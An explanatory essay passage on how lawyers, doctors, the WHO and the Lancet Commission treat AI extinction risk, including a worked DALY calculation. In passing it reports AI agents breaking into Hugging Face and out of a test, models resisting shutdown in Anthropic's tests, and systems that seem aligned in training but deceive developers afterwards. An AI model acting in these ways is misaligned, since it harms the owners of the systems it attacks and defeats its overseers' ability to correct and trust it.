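Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this would make subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described "intense competitive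 pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer acknowledged the danger, saying AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver to allow some safety discussions, while Altman had said the work need not wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

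These events count against part of *Nature*'s prediction, because the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI used the warnings to argue for federal safety requirements, not to claim that regulation was unnecessary. But their support for a joint slowdown reveals little about their motives. A company that slows down alone loses customers, so an executive who fears a catastrophe would want everyone to slow down together, as would one who wants to keep a lead and spend less on the race. Accepting rules that clearly hurt their own companies, such as legal liability for harm or inspectors they cannot dismiss, would be better evidence of sincerity.

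### Measures that serve both concerns

Some present harms could make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now may worsen other existential risks, an idea close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. People who disagree about extinction can therefore support some of the same measures. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take the danger seriously and want action on current problems partly because it could help prevent extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* rejects the focus on superintelligence but also argues that work on present problems would reduce long-term risks.

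Incident reporting is one such measure, because a single office could receive reports of a recruitment program that rejects qualified women and of an AI agent that breaks out of a test. Both kinds of report depend on employees being free to speak. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. A company also has to notice a problem before it can report it, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

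Independent audits would help address both extinction risk and present harms if the auditors had real authority. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators who depend on an AI company for access to be outmatched or to take jobs there, and he cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to check the energy company Enron. Anthropic's removal of key evidence from METR's published assessment shows how much control a company can keep over a voluntary inspection.

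Some conflicts over priorities would remain even if one institution handled both present harms and extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. An audit office with a fixed budget would still have to decide how many people should test for discrimination and how many should look for signs that a model is deceiving its developers.

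## How have doctors, medical journals and the WHO responded?

Since 2023, a small number of doctors and public health researchers have argued in medical journals that advanced AI threatens human survival. They mostly take the argument from AI researchers and add little evidence for it, but they bring experience of campaigning against nuclear weapons and negotiating health treaties. The World Health Organization (WHO) has focused on the AI that patients, doctors and hospitals use. Its call for caution in May 2023 did not mention extinction, and nobody raised the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement at a WHO press conference three days after the statement's release.

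### From lost jobs to extinction

The best-known medical article on the subject appeared in *BMJ Global Health* on 9 May 2023, three weeks before the extinction statement. In *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) describe three ways in which people could misuse narrow AI, which handles a limited range of tasks. They then turn to a separate threat from AGI that improves itself. The journal's publisher summarised their reasoning in a press release, BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*:

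| Threat | Possible harm | Example or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Control and manipulation | Loss of trust, conflict and oppression | Attempts to sway elections in Kenya, the United States and France; growing AI surveillance in China and at least 75 other countries |
| Autonomous weapons | Killing "at an industrial scale" | Factories could cheaply mass-produce armed drones that choose their own targets |
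| Loss of work | Illness linked to unemployment, and greater inequality | Forecasts that AI will eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs in a decade |
| Self-improving AGI | Harm to humans, or their subjugation | Machines far more intelligent than people could have access to weapons, robots and vital digital systems |

The first three threats work largely through the social determinants of health, conditions such as income, employment and political freedom that affect how long and how well people live. Public health researchers have studied some of these links for decades. The article, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, associates unemployment with heavier drinking, drug use, depression and a higher risk of suicide. Forecasts of job losses are much less certain, and the effect on health would depend on how governments supported people without work.

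The article also covers faults in medical AI. Taipei Times (2023) repeats its example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, so some were undertreated. Researchers can find such faults by comparing the readings with blood tests, and manufacturers can then correct them.

On AGI, Federspiel and colleagues reason that people are trying to build machines much more powerful than themselves, and that such machines might harm people deliberately or by accident. They conclude that this possibility "is real and has to be considered". That conclusion is modest, but it needs different evidence from the studies of unemployment and faulty oximeters, which don't show how likely such harm is. Readers who trust the group's judgement on the health effects of losing a job have no special reason to trust it on whether people could control AGI.

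Federspiel and colleagues treat AGI as a further danger with its own cause. Gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described two years later, would link the two parts of their article more closely, because surveillance, autonomous weapons and job losses could all be early stages of it.

The press release made stronger claims than the article. The article's abstract says that self-improving AGI "could pose" an existential threat, while the press release says that certain types of AI "pose" one. The article calls the threat from AGI "potentially all-encompassing", and the press release drops "potentially".

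Federspiel and colleagues wanted to prohibit certain types and uses of AI, and they supported a moratorium on developing self-improving AGI. Becker's Hospital Review reported the moratorium accurately in *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*, but BMJ Group's headline broadened the demand to a halt on AI research and development until governments regulated it. Taken literally, that would also have stopped work on software that helps doctors read X-rays.

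Outside experts reviewed the article, according to the press release, which labels it "Analysis; Opinion". Peer review can improve the reasoning in an opinion article, but the possibilities the article raises are still not research findings.

### Later articles in medical journals

Faerron Guzmán (2024), in *Global health in the age of AI*, starts with inequality. He expects companies to offer the best health technology to people in rich countries first and warns that insurers' algorithms can deny cover to minorities. The most drastic risk he describes is misaligned AI, which he says could disrupt supply chains, economies and essential utilities, or interfere with nuclear weapons.

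This gives a clearer route to mass death than a general appeal to superior intelligence, because cities need electricity, clean water and regular food deliveries. But it is a better argument for catastrophe than for extinction, because many people could survive the collapse of these systems, and some communities depend on them very little.

Some estimates of existential risk have changed when medical authors cited them. In discussing engineered disease, the 2024 article *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats* attributes to Toby Ord an "imminent probability" of existential catastrophe of 16.67%. Ord's estimate was roughly one in six, and it covered all existential risks over the next century. The two decimal places make a personal judgement look like a measurement, and "imminent" leaves out the hundred-year period.

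In *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health*, Armitage (2025) sets out the AI safety argument for a medical audience in more detail. He divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. Attackers might use AGI to alter patients' records, spread false information that discourages vaccination, or develop biological weapons. A misaligned AGI might pursue a worthy aim in a terrible way, such as trying to improve maternal health by forcibly sterilising women, since women who never become pregnant cannot die in childbirth.

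Doctors can easily recognise the problem, because a hospital can also meet a target in ways that harm patients. But the example is open to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody would trust important work to a machine that takes instructions so literally. That objection does not apply to another system Armitage describes, which appears aligned during training but behaves differently afterwards.

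Armitage had been more confident a few months earlier, when he wrote in an essay for BJGP Life that a superintelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. The September article repeats most of the sentence but omits that claim, and lists resistance to shutdown among the things a misaligned AGI might attempt. The weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the models in Anthropic's tests took the harmful option only some of the time.

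He takes his dates for AGI from the AI Impacts survey, but still does not report that the typical researcher in it put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at about 5%, a figure that would help his readers. Instead, he lists human extinction in a table of public health impacts that also includes compromised patient safety. Classifying extinction as a health problem does not make it more likely or give doctors any special knowledge of how to prevent it.

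### A medical specialty for extinction

Devin Kellis goes further and proposes a new branch of medicine in *Why Should Extinction Medicine Be a Specialty?* (2025). The paper describes a fictional doctor whose patients are distressed about climate change. The doctor calls a meeting, and several colleagues walk out when they hear how many people climate change might kill. The doctor doubts that it would cause human extinction, but wonders whether to stop treating individual patients and work on threats to humanity as a whole.

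Kellis proposes a specialty called "extinction medicine", which would let doctors work on preventing human extinction without leaving the profession. Unlike some diseases, which doctors can cure after they begin, extinction can only be prevented. Kellis also points out that a surgeon trains for nearly a decade, while people who try to protect all of humanity need no training. The specialty would have its own professional society, code of ethics, fellowship programme and journal.

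Kellis mentions AI only once in this proposal, alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as something that could lead to deadlier weapons and so make a global war more dangerous. That is a concern about malicious use, so the article gives no medical support to the argument that humans will lose control of AI.

Kellis suggests a useful test for any claim about extinction, which is whether a credible scientific mechanism could reduce the human population to zero. The article does not apply this test to AI, but RAND's study of routes to extinction did something similar.

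The comparison with other specialties also has a weakness. Kellis notes that lifestyle medicine became a formal specialty after researchers discovered how inactivity, diet and isolation damage health. Its doctors can try a treatment and see whether patients improve. Specialists in extinction medicine could learn from smaller disasters and from the extinction of other species, but they could never compare treated patients with untreated ones.

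Kellis also edited the August 2025 issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, in which the proposal appeared. In the issue's editorial, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, Kellis (2025) asks health workers to take threats to humanity seriously but to be wary of the movement that popularized the term "existential risk". Kellis traces part of that movement to transhumanism, which aims to use technology to turn people into something more capable than humans, and connects it with the history of eugenics. Doctors who campaign against nuclear war want to protect vulnerable people alive today, while some transhumanists want to make sure that superior "posthumans" can one day settle in space.

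The editorial shows that someone can care about extinction while rejecting the philosophy that Gebru and Torres criticise. The journal states that its authors' views are not necessarily those of the American Medical Association (AMA), so the editorial is not evidence that the AMA has taken a position.

### Can doctors repeat their campaign against nuclear war?

Several of these authors take the physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons as a model. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for explaining what nuclear war would do to people's health and for bringing doctors together across Cold War divisions. Two of the *BMJ Global Health* article's five authors were Ruth Mitchell, who chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña, who was its co-president. The idea of broadening the campaign dates back to at least 1991, when a proposal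 cited by Kellis called for IPPNW to address anything that endangered "global security".

Armitage wants health workers to form a similar coalition on AI. It would study how automation affects mental health, assess AI's contribution to biological threats and explain technical dangers to politicians. He argues that doctors have the public's trust, international networks and practice in weighing benefits against uncertain harms, which would all be useful for explaining the risks of AI.

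Doctors' medical knowledge would help less in campaigning about AI than it did against nuclear war. The doctors who campaigned against nuclear war knew about burns and radiation sickness from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could say with authority that hospitals would not cope. Nobody has treated victims of a misaligned AGI, and medical training doesn't help anyone judge whether a model is deceiving its developers. Many doctors also now use AI at work, whereas the earlier campaigners opposed a weapon they never used.

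The model fits better when the concern is AI in nuclear weapons systems. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* focuses on AI in systems that control nuclear weapons. It describes false alarms and technical errors that could have led to a launch if people had followed the rules instead of using their judgement. The organisation has decades of experience with this subject and can make a specific demand, which is to keep people in charge of launch decisions.

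Faerron Guzmán prefers the model of a health treaty. He proposes a Global AI Treaty that would ban the most harmful uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and hold countries and companies to agreed principles. His precedents are the WHO's tobacco convention and the pandemic accord that countries were negotiating at the time. Negotiators of the tobacco convention had decades of research on how many people smoking kills, but countries negotiating over AGI would first have to agree on how dangerous it is.

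A treaty might also be unable to stop a determined government. In June 2023, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the WHO's Director-General, told reporters that the pandemic accord would not let the WHO override any country's policies, and that countries would apply it under their own laws. A similar AI treaty could set common standards, but a country that expected to win a race to superintelligence could refuse to join.

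Faerron Guzmán's argument about fairness is stronger. When the first effective HIV medicines arrived, some of the worst-affected countries could not get them. He fears that, without coordination, poor countries will again lack the tools they need. This risk is a good reason for countries to cooperate on AI, whether or not AI could cause human extinction.

### Precaution and the cost of delay

Federspiel and colleagues ask doctors to base their advocacy on the precautionary principle, which calls for acting against a serious danger before there is complete proof of it. Medicine already applies this principle in part, since a company must usually show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Applied to AI, the principle would require developers to show that the benefits outweigh the risks, which the group considers "far from clear," according to Advisory Board (2023).

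A drug company can run a trial to settle whether its drug is safe, but nobody has designed a trial that could prove a superintelligent system would remain under control. A moratorium that required such proof might never end. According to BMJ Group, the doctors wanted a moratorium until governments had properly regulated AI. Governments could meet that condition, though people would disagree about what counts as proper regulation.

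Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths if AI would have improved health care. Nicola Magnavita, a specialist in occupational health, stresses the possible benefits in *Superintelligence* (2026), an editorial for a special issue on the future of health care. Magnavita hopes that AI can help ageing societies look after more people with chronic diseases, and that superintelligence could produce new drugs, materials and sources of energy.

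Magnavita also fears that governments will use superintelligence for war, that a few companies will keep its benefits for themselves, and that it might act outside human control. Magnavita adds that people's choices could even hasten "the end of homo sapiens". On misuse and misalignment, the editorial cites Armitage's article, so it brings that argument to new readers but adds no independent evidence for it.

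One of Magnavita's examples suggests that many of the benefits do not require superintelligence. Obstructive sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep, affects 54% of Italian adults, but doctors diagnose only 4% of cases and treat fewer than 2%. Doctors already know how to recognise and treat it, so the main problem is reaching patients. Existing AI might help with that. A moratorium on self-improving AGI would not prevent this use, but the halt to all AI research in BMJ Group's headline could.

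### What the WHO has published

A week after the *BMJ Global Health* article, WHO (2023) called for caution in using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It warned of biased training data, wrong answers that sound authoritative, poor protection of patients' data and convincing disinformation. It wanted clear evidence of benefit before the models were widely used in routine care. The statement does not mention extinction, AGI or loss of control.

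WHO's *Virtual press conference on global health issues transcript* (2023) shows that nobody asked about the extinction statement at the organization's next press conference, on 2 June. Reporters asked about infections in newborn babies in France, vaping in Malaysia and medicine shortages in Mexico. The only question about AI was about using ChatGPT for diagnosis, and the host was not sure whether any of the WHO's specialists on the subject were in the room.

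Michael Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergencies programme, answered instead. He said the WHO used AI to look for early signs of epidemics, but warned that people could misuse it. His programme was studying how AI and the misuse of biological agents might come together, which he called "a powerful combination". He added that the WHO's chief scientist was leading work on dual-use technologies, which people can use for good or harm. Ryan was describing malicious use that could cause a catastrophe. Nobody asked him about extinction, so his answer does not show what he or the WHO thought about it.

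In January 2024, the WHO published much longer advice, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, on large multimodal models, which can work with several kinds of data, such as text and images. The WHO warns that doctors may overlook a model's mistakes or lose skills they no longer practise. It cites a study in which language models invented information 3% to 27% of the time when asked to summarise simple facts. The executive summary and the chapters on risks and on developing the models do not mention extinction, AGI or humans losing control of AI.

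In its guidance, the WHO warns that models could undermine "human epistemic authority", meaning people's position as the source and judge of knowledge, because users increasingly treat plausible answers as facts. It says this could make people less able to use knowledge safely in medicine and other systems that society depends on. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry about culture, but the WHO does not suggest that the loss would be permanent or threaten human survival.

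Some terms in the WHO's guidance also have a narrower meaning than they do in AI safety. The principle that humans should "remain in control" refers to health systems and medical decisions. The WHO also recommends that governments require "corrigibility", which AI safety researchers use to mean that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. The guidance lists the word with predictability and cybersecurity but does not define it, so it may mean only that people can fix a model's errors. The WHO mentions an early suggestion of a moratorium on developing such models, then notes that most governments now prefer to direct AI towards useful purposes.

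*Nature* covered the WHO's guidance under the headline *Medical AI could be ‘dangerous’ for poorer nations, WHO warns* (Adam, 2024). The danger was that companies train most models on data from rich countries, so a model might recommend treatment that is unsuitable or unavailable elsewhere. GZERO Media's *The WHO’s AI warning* quotes a WHO official as saying the last thing the organisation wanted was for AI to spread or worsen inequality and bias.

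### Does the WHO's mandate explain the difference?

The WHO's role explains much of the difference between its publications and the doctors' warnings. The WHO's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* gives its overall goal as helping member countries use AI to provide better health care. The WHO's 2024 guidance therefore relies on the powers of health authorities. Regulators can refuse to approve a medical product, ministries can set conditions when they buy software, and hospitals can train their staff.

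These powers apply when someone offers an AI system for medical use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had no medical purpose, so a health regulator would probably never have examined them.

The mandate explains only part of this, because the WHO's guidance also covers effects of AI far outside hospitals, including job losses, the market power of technology companies, and the energy and water that data centres use. It treats AI's carbon emissions as a health problem partly because the WHO expects climate change to cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress. Researchers can study each of those causes and revise the estimate. No comparable estimate existed for extinction by AI, although the Lancet Commission later tried to produce one from forecasts.

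The WHO takes a precautionary approach to AI in health care. In its guidance, it puts the burden of proof on developers and says nobody should assume their products are safe, effective or better than existing methods. This resembles what Federspiel and colleagues want for AGI, but regulators can check a program that reads X-rays against the diagnoses of experienced doctors.

Engineered disease fits within the WHO's existing work more easily than any other part of the extinction debate, because the WHO's emergency staff already look for outbreaks, whatever their cause. The WHO can therefore do more to prevent this possible route to extinction without deciding whether humans are likely to lose control of AI.

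## How did the Lancet Commission count AI as a threat to health?

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health estimated that action against malicious AI could save about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, less than half its figure for obesity. It still put malicious AI at the top of its list because it judged that only AI and nuclear war could plausibly cause human extinction this century. The AI figure is an average over many possible futures, most of which include no such disaster. It depends on forecasts from 2022, and the choice of forecasters can change the estimate more than sevenfold.

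### How AI got onto the list

*The Lancet* is a leading medical journal, and its commissions are groups of experts who report on major health questions. This commission's chairs were Natalia Kanem, who headed the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) when the work began, and Christopher Murray, a doctor and health economist who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. IHME supplied a risk analysis of 204 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

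The Commission's first plans did not mention AI. In IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), Murray named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier. UNFPA later included AI among the emerging threats that about 30 commissioners were considering. Before the report appeared, the Washington think tank CSIS called malicious AI a "wildcard" in a podcast summary, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*. Murray had hoped to publish by the end of 2024, but the Commission presented its findings on 11 October 2026, at the World Health Summit in Berlin.

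The commissioners examined hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. They wanted the largest causes of future health loss that policy could still reduce. Anderson reported from the launch that Kanem called this definition "deliberately inclusive", which is why the list includes obesity and poor education as well as nuclear war.

The Commission arranged its findings as a pyramid. Malicious AI and nuclear conflict are at the top, as the two threats with "extinction potential" before 2100. The next tier has 15 "major catastrophic threats", from smoking and air pollution to conventional war and natural pandemics. The Commission forecast that each would cause the loss of more than a billion years of healthy life. The bottom tier has a wider set of diseases and risks.

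### What a DALY measures

The Commission compared these threats using the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Researchers calculate it by adding two kinds of loss:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × severity of the condition)

Severity runs from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for 20 years with a condition of severity 0.1 counts as two. Health ministries can use DALYs to compare a disease that kills a few people with one that makes millions slightly ill.

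For each threat, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, then took the difference. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* calls the result "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs. "Amenable" means that policy could prevent the loss, and "expected" means an average weighted by how likely each outcome is. For climate change, the two futures were warming of about 1.8°C and warming of 4.4°C, and the difference was 1.89 billion DALYs.

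COVID-19 cost about 0.5 billion DALYs, which gives a sense of scale:

| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | Equivalent in COVID-19 pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | 46 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion | 32 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion | 28 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | 21 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion | 19 |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | 4 |

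Europa Press reports the figures for AI and nuclear conflict. *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a user-posted article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the same two figures, though both reports may have drawn on the same launch material.

The pyramid and the table rank AI differently because the top of the pyramid reflects the worst that could happen, while the table reflects the average loss that policy could prevent. A government that used only the table would give obesity a much higher priority than AI.

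The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, explains that the Commission calculated each threat separately, although one person's poor health can have several causes. The Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury from 2025 to 2100 is 246 billion DALYs.

### Turning a probability into lost years

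Researchers can estimate the burden of obesity from decades of data on body weight, illness and death, but they have no such data on human extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins warn that studying it involves deep uncertainty. The Commission therefore used expert opinion and the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at about 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%.

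The following calculation is an illustration, not the Commission's own. It assumes a population of 9 billion, a little below the peak of 9.5 billion that the Commission projects for 2064, and 45 healthy years lost per death. With the superforecasters' estimate:

9 billion people × 0.4% = 36 million expected deaths

36 million deaths × 45 years = 1.6 billion DALYs

Nobody predicts that AI will kill exactly 36 million people. The figure averages a 99.6% chance of no extinction with a 0.4% chance that everyone dies. The same method gives very different results for other estimates:

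| Source of the estimate | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts | 0.088% | 8 million | 0.4 billion |
| All superforecasters | 0.4% | 36 million | 1.6 billion |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | 270 million | 12 billion |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said "more than 10%" within a decade | 10% | 900 million | 41 billion |

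AI's place in the ranking therefore depends on whose estimate the Commission uses. AI would rank below climate change with the superforecasters' figure and close to income inequality with the experts' figure. It would overtake obesity at a probability of about 5.7%. The lowest estimate in the table would put it below the Commission's threshold of a billion DALYs.

The totals also depend on the number of years lost per death. Europa Press reports that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths and 9.35 billion DALYs, or about 70 DALYs per death. Illness among survivors or a large number of children among the dead would raise this ratio. At 70 years per death instead of 45, the superforecasters' estimate for AI comes to 2.5 billion DALYs and the experts' to 19 billion.

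The Commission's 10.4 billion DALYs lies between those results. Averaging 0.4% and 3% gives a 1.7% chance of extinction, which at 70 DALYs per death comes to 10.7 billion. The close match may be a coincidence, because the Commission's figure may include disasters that people survive and should exclude any risk that remains in the best plausible future. But if the Commission did average the two groups, the estimate from the 29 AI experts accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total.

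Disasters short of extinction would add to the expected deaths in this illustration. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and experts gave 12%. Subtracting the chance of extinction leaves about 1.75% and 9%. If each of these disasters killed exactly a tenth of the population, they would add about 16 million expected deaths using the superforecasters' figures and 81 million using the experts'. Subtracting one median from another is a rough method, but it suggests that extinction accounts for most of the expected deaths for both groups.

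### Four-year-old forecasts

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, and its participants gave higher estimates when the organisers later asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. By the method above, with 45 years per death, the superforecasters' 1% gives about 4 billion DALYs and the experts' 6% gives about 24 billion. A change in beliefs about when AGI will arrive could by itself move AI's estimated burden from well below that of obesity to slightly above it.

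Some newer forecasts are higher, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel thought an AI catastrophe slightly less likely than the tournament's experts had, even when told to assume rapid progress. The Commission's AI figure is out of date, but a new estimate could be higher or lower.

### What "malicious AI" includes

As Cribb (2026) describes it in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, the category is broader than its label, which suggests people using AI as a weapon. The report's own example is the use of AI to create new biological weapons. Cribb's description includes attacks on governments and financial systems, and AI-generated falsehoods that spread through medicine, politics and food supplies. Cribb then quotes the report's last route to disaster, "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence".

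This last route does not require anyone to intend harm. Cribb's direct quotation is better evidence of what the report covers than 凤凰网's claim that the Commission sees biological weapons as the only route.

The broader meaning also fits the forecasts better, because the tournament asked whether AI would cause extinction, whether or not anyone intended it. A health ministry that took the label literally might attribute all 10.4 billion DALYs to deliberate attacks and spend its money on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could help stop an engineered epidemic but would do little about an AI system that nobody could switch off.

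The list also has no obvious place for a pathogen that people engineered without AI, although it includes "naturally occurring pandemics" and AI-assisted biological weapons.

### Different standards of evidence

The Commission held some threats to a stricter test than AI. Europa Press notes that the climate figure covers only direct harms that researchers can measure today, such as those from extreme heat and air pollution. It leaves out drought, displacement and effects on mental health, so the true burden is probably larger. The table puts AI's burden at more than five times that of climate change, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the AI figure consists largely or entirely of harm that has not happened.

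The Commission left mirror life, such as the mirror bacteria that worry biologists, off the list because nobody has created it and it was too early to quantify the danger. Cribb reports that the Commission also considered the evidence on plastics, pesticides and heavy metals too incomplete for reliable predictions. Like mirror life, the uncontrollable AGI in the report does not exist yet, but forecasters had already estimated the probability of extinction by AI. Having an estimate made AI easier to include, but it did not mean the danger was better understood than the health effects of pesticides.

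It also left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, which could in theory cause extinction, because they are very unlikely before 2100. That decision is easier to defend, since astronomers and geologists can estimate how often such events happen.

Nuclear war falls in between. Nobody has fought a large one, but the Commission counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These incidents show how a war might start, though they don't give its probability. The nuclear figure does not depend on extinction. A 2.7% chance of a war that killed 5 billion people would produce about 133 million expected deaths, even if the other 4 billion survived. This matters because RAND's team, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins all doubted that such a war would cause extinction.

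### Average losses and actual losses

High body weight makes people ill every year, and researchers can correct their forecasts as new data arrive. A very effective new drug could make the obesity figure far too high, but the error would be clear within a few years. The AI figure depends on a single event that may never happen. If the experts' 3% estimate is right, there is a 97% chance that AI causes no extinction this century and a 3% chance that it causes the loss of about 405 billion DALYs, under the illustration's assumptions. That loss would exceed the Commission's forecast for all disease and injury over the whole period.

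Averaging such outcomes is a normal way to think about rare disasters, but the probability for AI is a guess, and any error in it produces a proportional error in the number of DALYs.

DALYs also leave out part of what makes extinction distinctive, because they count the years that living people lose but not the lives of people who would never be born. By this measure, killing 9 billion people in one disaster is as bad as the same number of equally early deaths spread over a century, although only the disaster would end human history. That difference is central to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The Commission's method therefore gives a lower value to preventing extinction than many longtermists would, and people can use it without accepting longtermism.

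Total DALYs are also a poor guide when a threat changes how many people exist, even if the deaths in an extinction are counted. Dockrill explains that better education reduces the projected burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, since a smaller population has fewer people to fall ill. By the same reasoning, a world without people would have no burden of disease, so extinction would appear to improve health if its deaths were not counted.

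### From a "tenuous" conclusion to an apocalypse

According to Cribb, the Commission said that both threats combine "a potentially immense consequence with a probability that is much less than one", and called this conclusion "tenuous". At the launch, Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction".

*The Lancet*'s accompanying editorial used more dramatic language. According to bdnews24.com's *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), which relays a report by *The Guardian*, the editorial warned that such disasters could amount to an apocalypse. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) says at the top that the two dangers are unlikely but "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity" if they came about. Euronews' headline, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026),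 does not mention the low likelihood.

Two other accounts contain clearer mistakes. 凤凰网 claims in its headline that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, apparently because AI's total of 10.4 billion is higher than the 9.35 billion for nuclear weapons. Those totals combine probability with harm, so they can't show which threat is more likely to cause extinction. Cribb reports a collective estimate of 10% for extinction by AI, which conflicts with the 0.4% and 3% that Anderson took from the report. Cribb may have confused extinction with the tournament's separate question about disasters that kill more than 10% of humanity.

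Heidy Khlaaf objects that nobody can test such percentages, a point 凤凰网 repeats. Her objection also applies to the Commission's figure. Converting a percentage into DALYs does not make it testable, and the familiar unit may make the objection easier to overlook.

The same article quotes Gary Marcus on a related scenario, in which AI agents take over the internet. Marcus calls the idea absurd because large companies such as Google and Amazon run much of the internet's infrastructure, and agents could hardly control it for long without a government's help. He also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's strongest Mythos model could break into only small, poorly defended systems on its own. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but Hugging Face shut them out within about two days, and an extinction scenario would need permanent control.

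### What the Commission recommends

The Commission makes three main recommendations. Governments should build and fund health systems that are ready for many kinds of threat, and greatly increase investment in breakthrough innovation in areas such as health, climate and technology. They should also set up a "Monitor of 21st Century Global Threats to Health" to track the dangers and update the estimates.

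None of these is specific to AI. A stronger health system could detect an engineered epidemic and treat its victims, whether or not AI had helped to create the pathogen. It could do much less about loss of control, which depends mainly on what AI developers do. More money for technology could pay for safety research, but it could also speed up development of the systems that worry the Commission. According to Век's *Ожирение, ИИ и ядерный конфликт* (2026), a Russian report on the findings, *The Lancet*'s editors thought the Commission's most important contribution might be to move global health beyond looking at individual harms.

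The ranking shows how much healthy life policies might save but not what they would cost. Suppose a $10 billion safety programme removed 1% of the burden from AI (both figures are invented). If that burden is 10.4 billion DALYs, the programme would cost about $96 for each DALY it prevented. With the 1.6 billion in the superforecasters' illustration, it would cost about $620. Health services in rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars for an extra year of healthy life, so the programme would look like good value on either estimate.

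It is harder to know whether the programme would remove 1% of the risk, and no trial could establish this. Murray and Kanem's method still requires an answer, because it counts a DALY as amenable only if some policy would avert it.

The proposed monitor could at least replace the 2022 forecasts, and CSIS describes a yearly review. The monitor would help most if it published each disaster's probability separately from the harm it would do. A government that trusted the superforecasters more than the AI experts could then work out its own ranking.

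## What do official scientific assessments conclude?

Official assessments treat a catastrophic loss of control over AI as possible, but most do not estimate its probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, found that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for such a loss of control. In September 2026, a United Nations panel concluded that the main conditions for loss of control had been present together in the Hugging Face attack, but it did not predict a severe case. A House of Lords committee came closest to an estimate, judging in 2024 that an existential catastrophe was "highly likely" not to happen within a decade.

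### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report?

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared summary of the evidence, and Bengio has chaired both editions of the resulting report. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser for the second edition. China nominated one, but the United States is not listed among the nominators. The advisers gave technical feedback, but an independent writing team decided what to publish, so governments supported the work without endorsing its findings.

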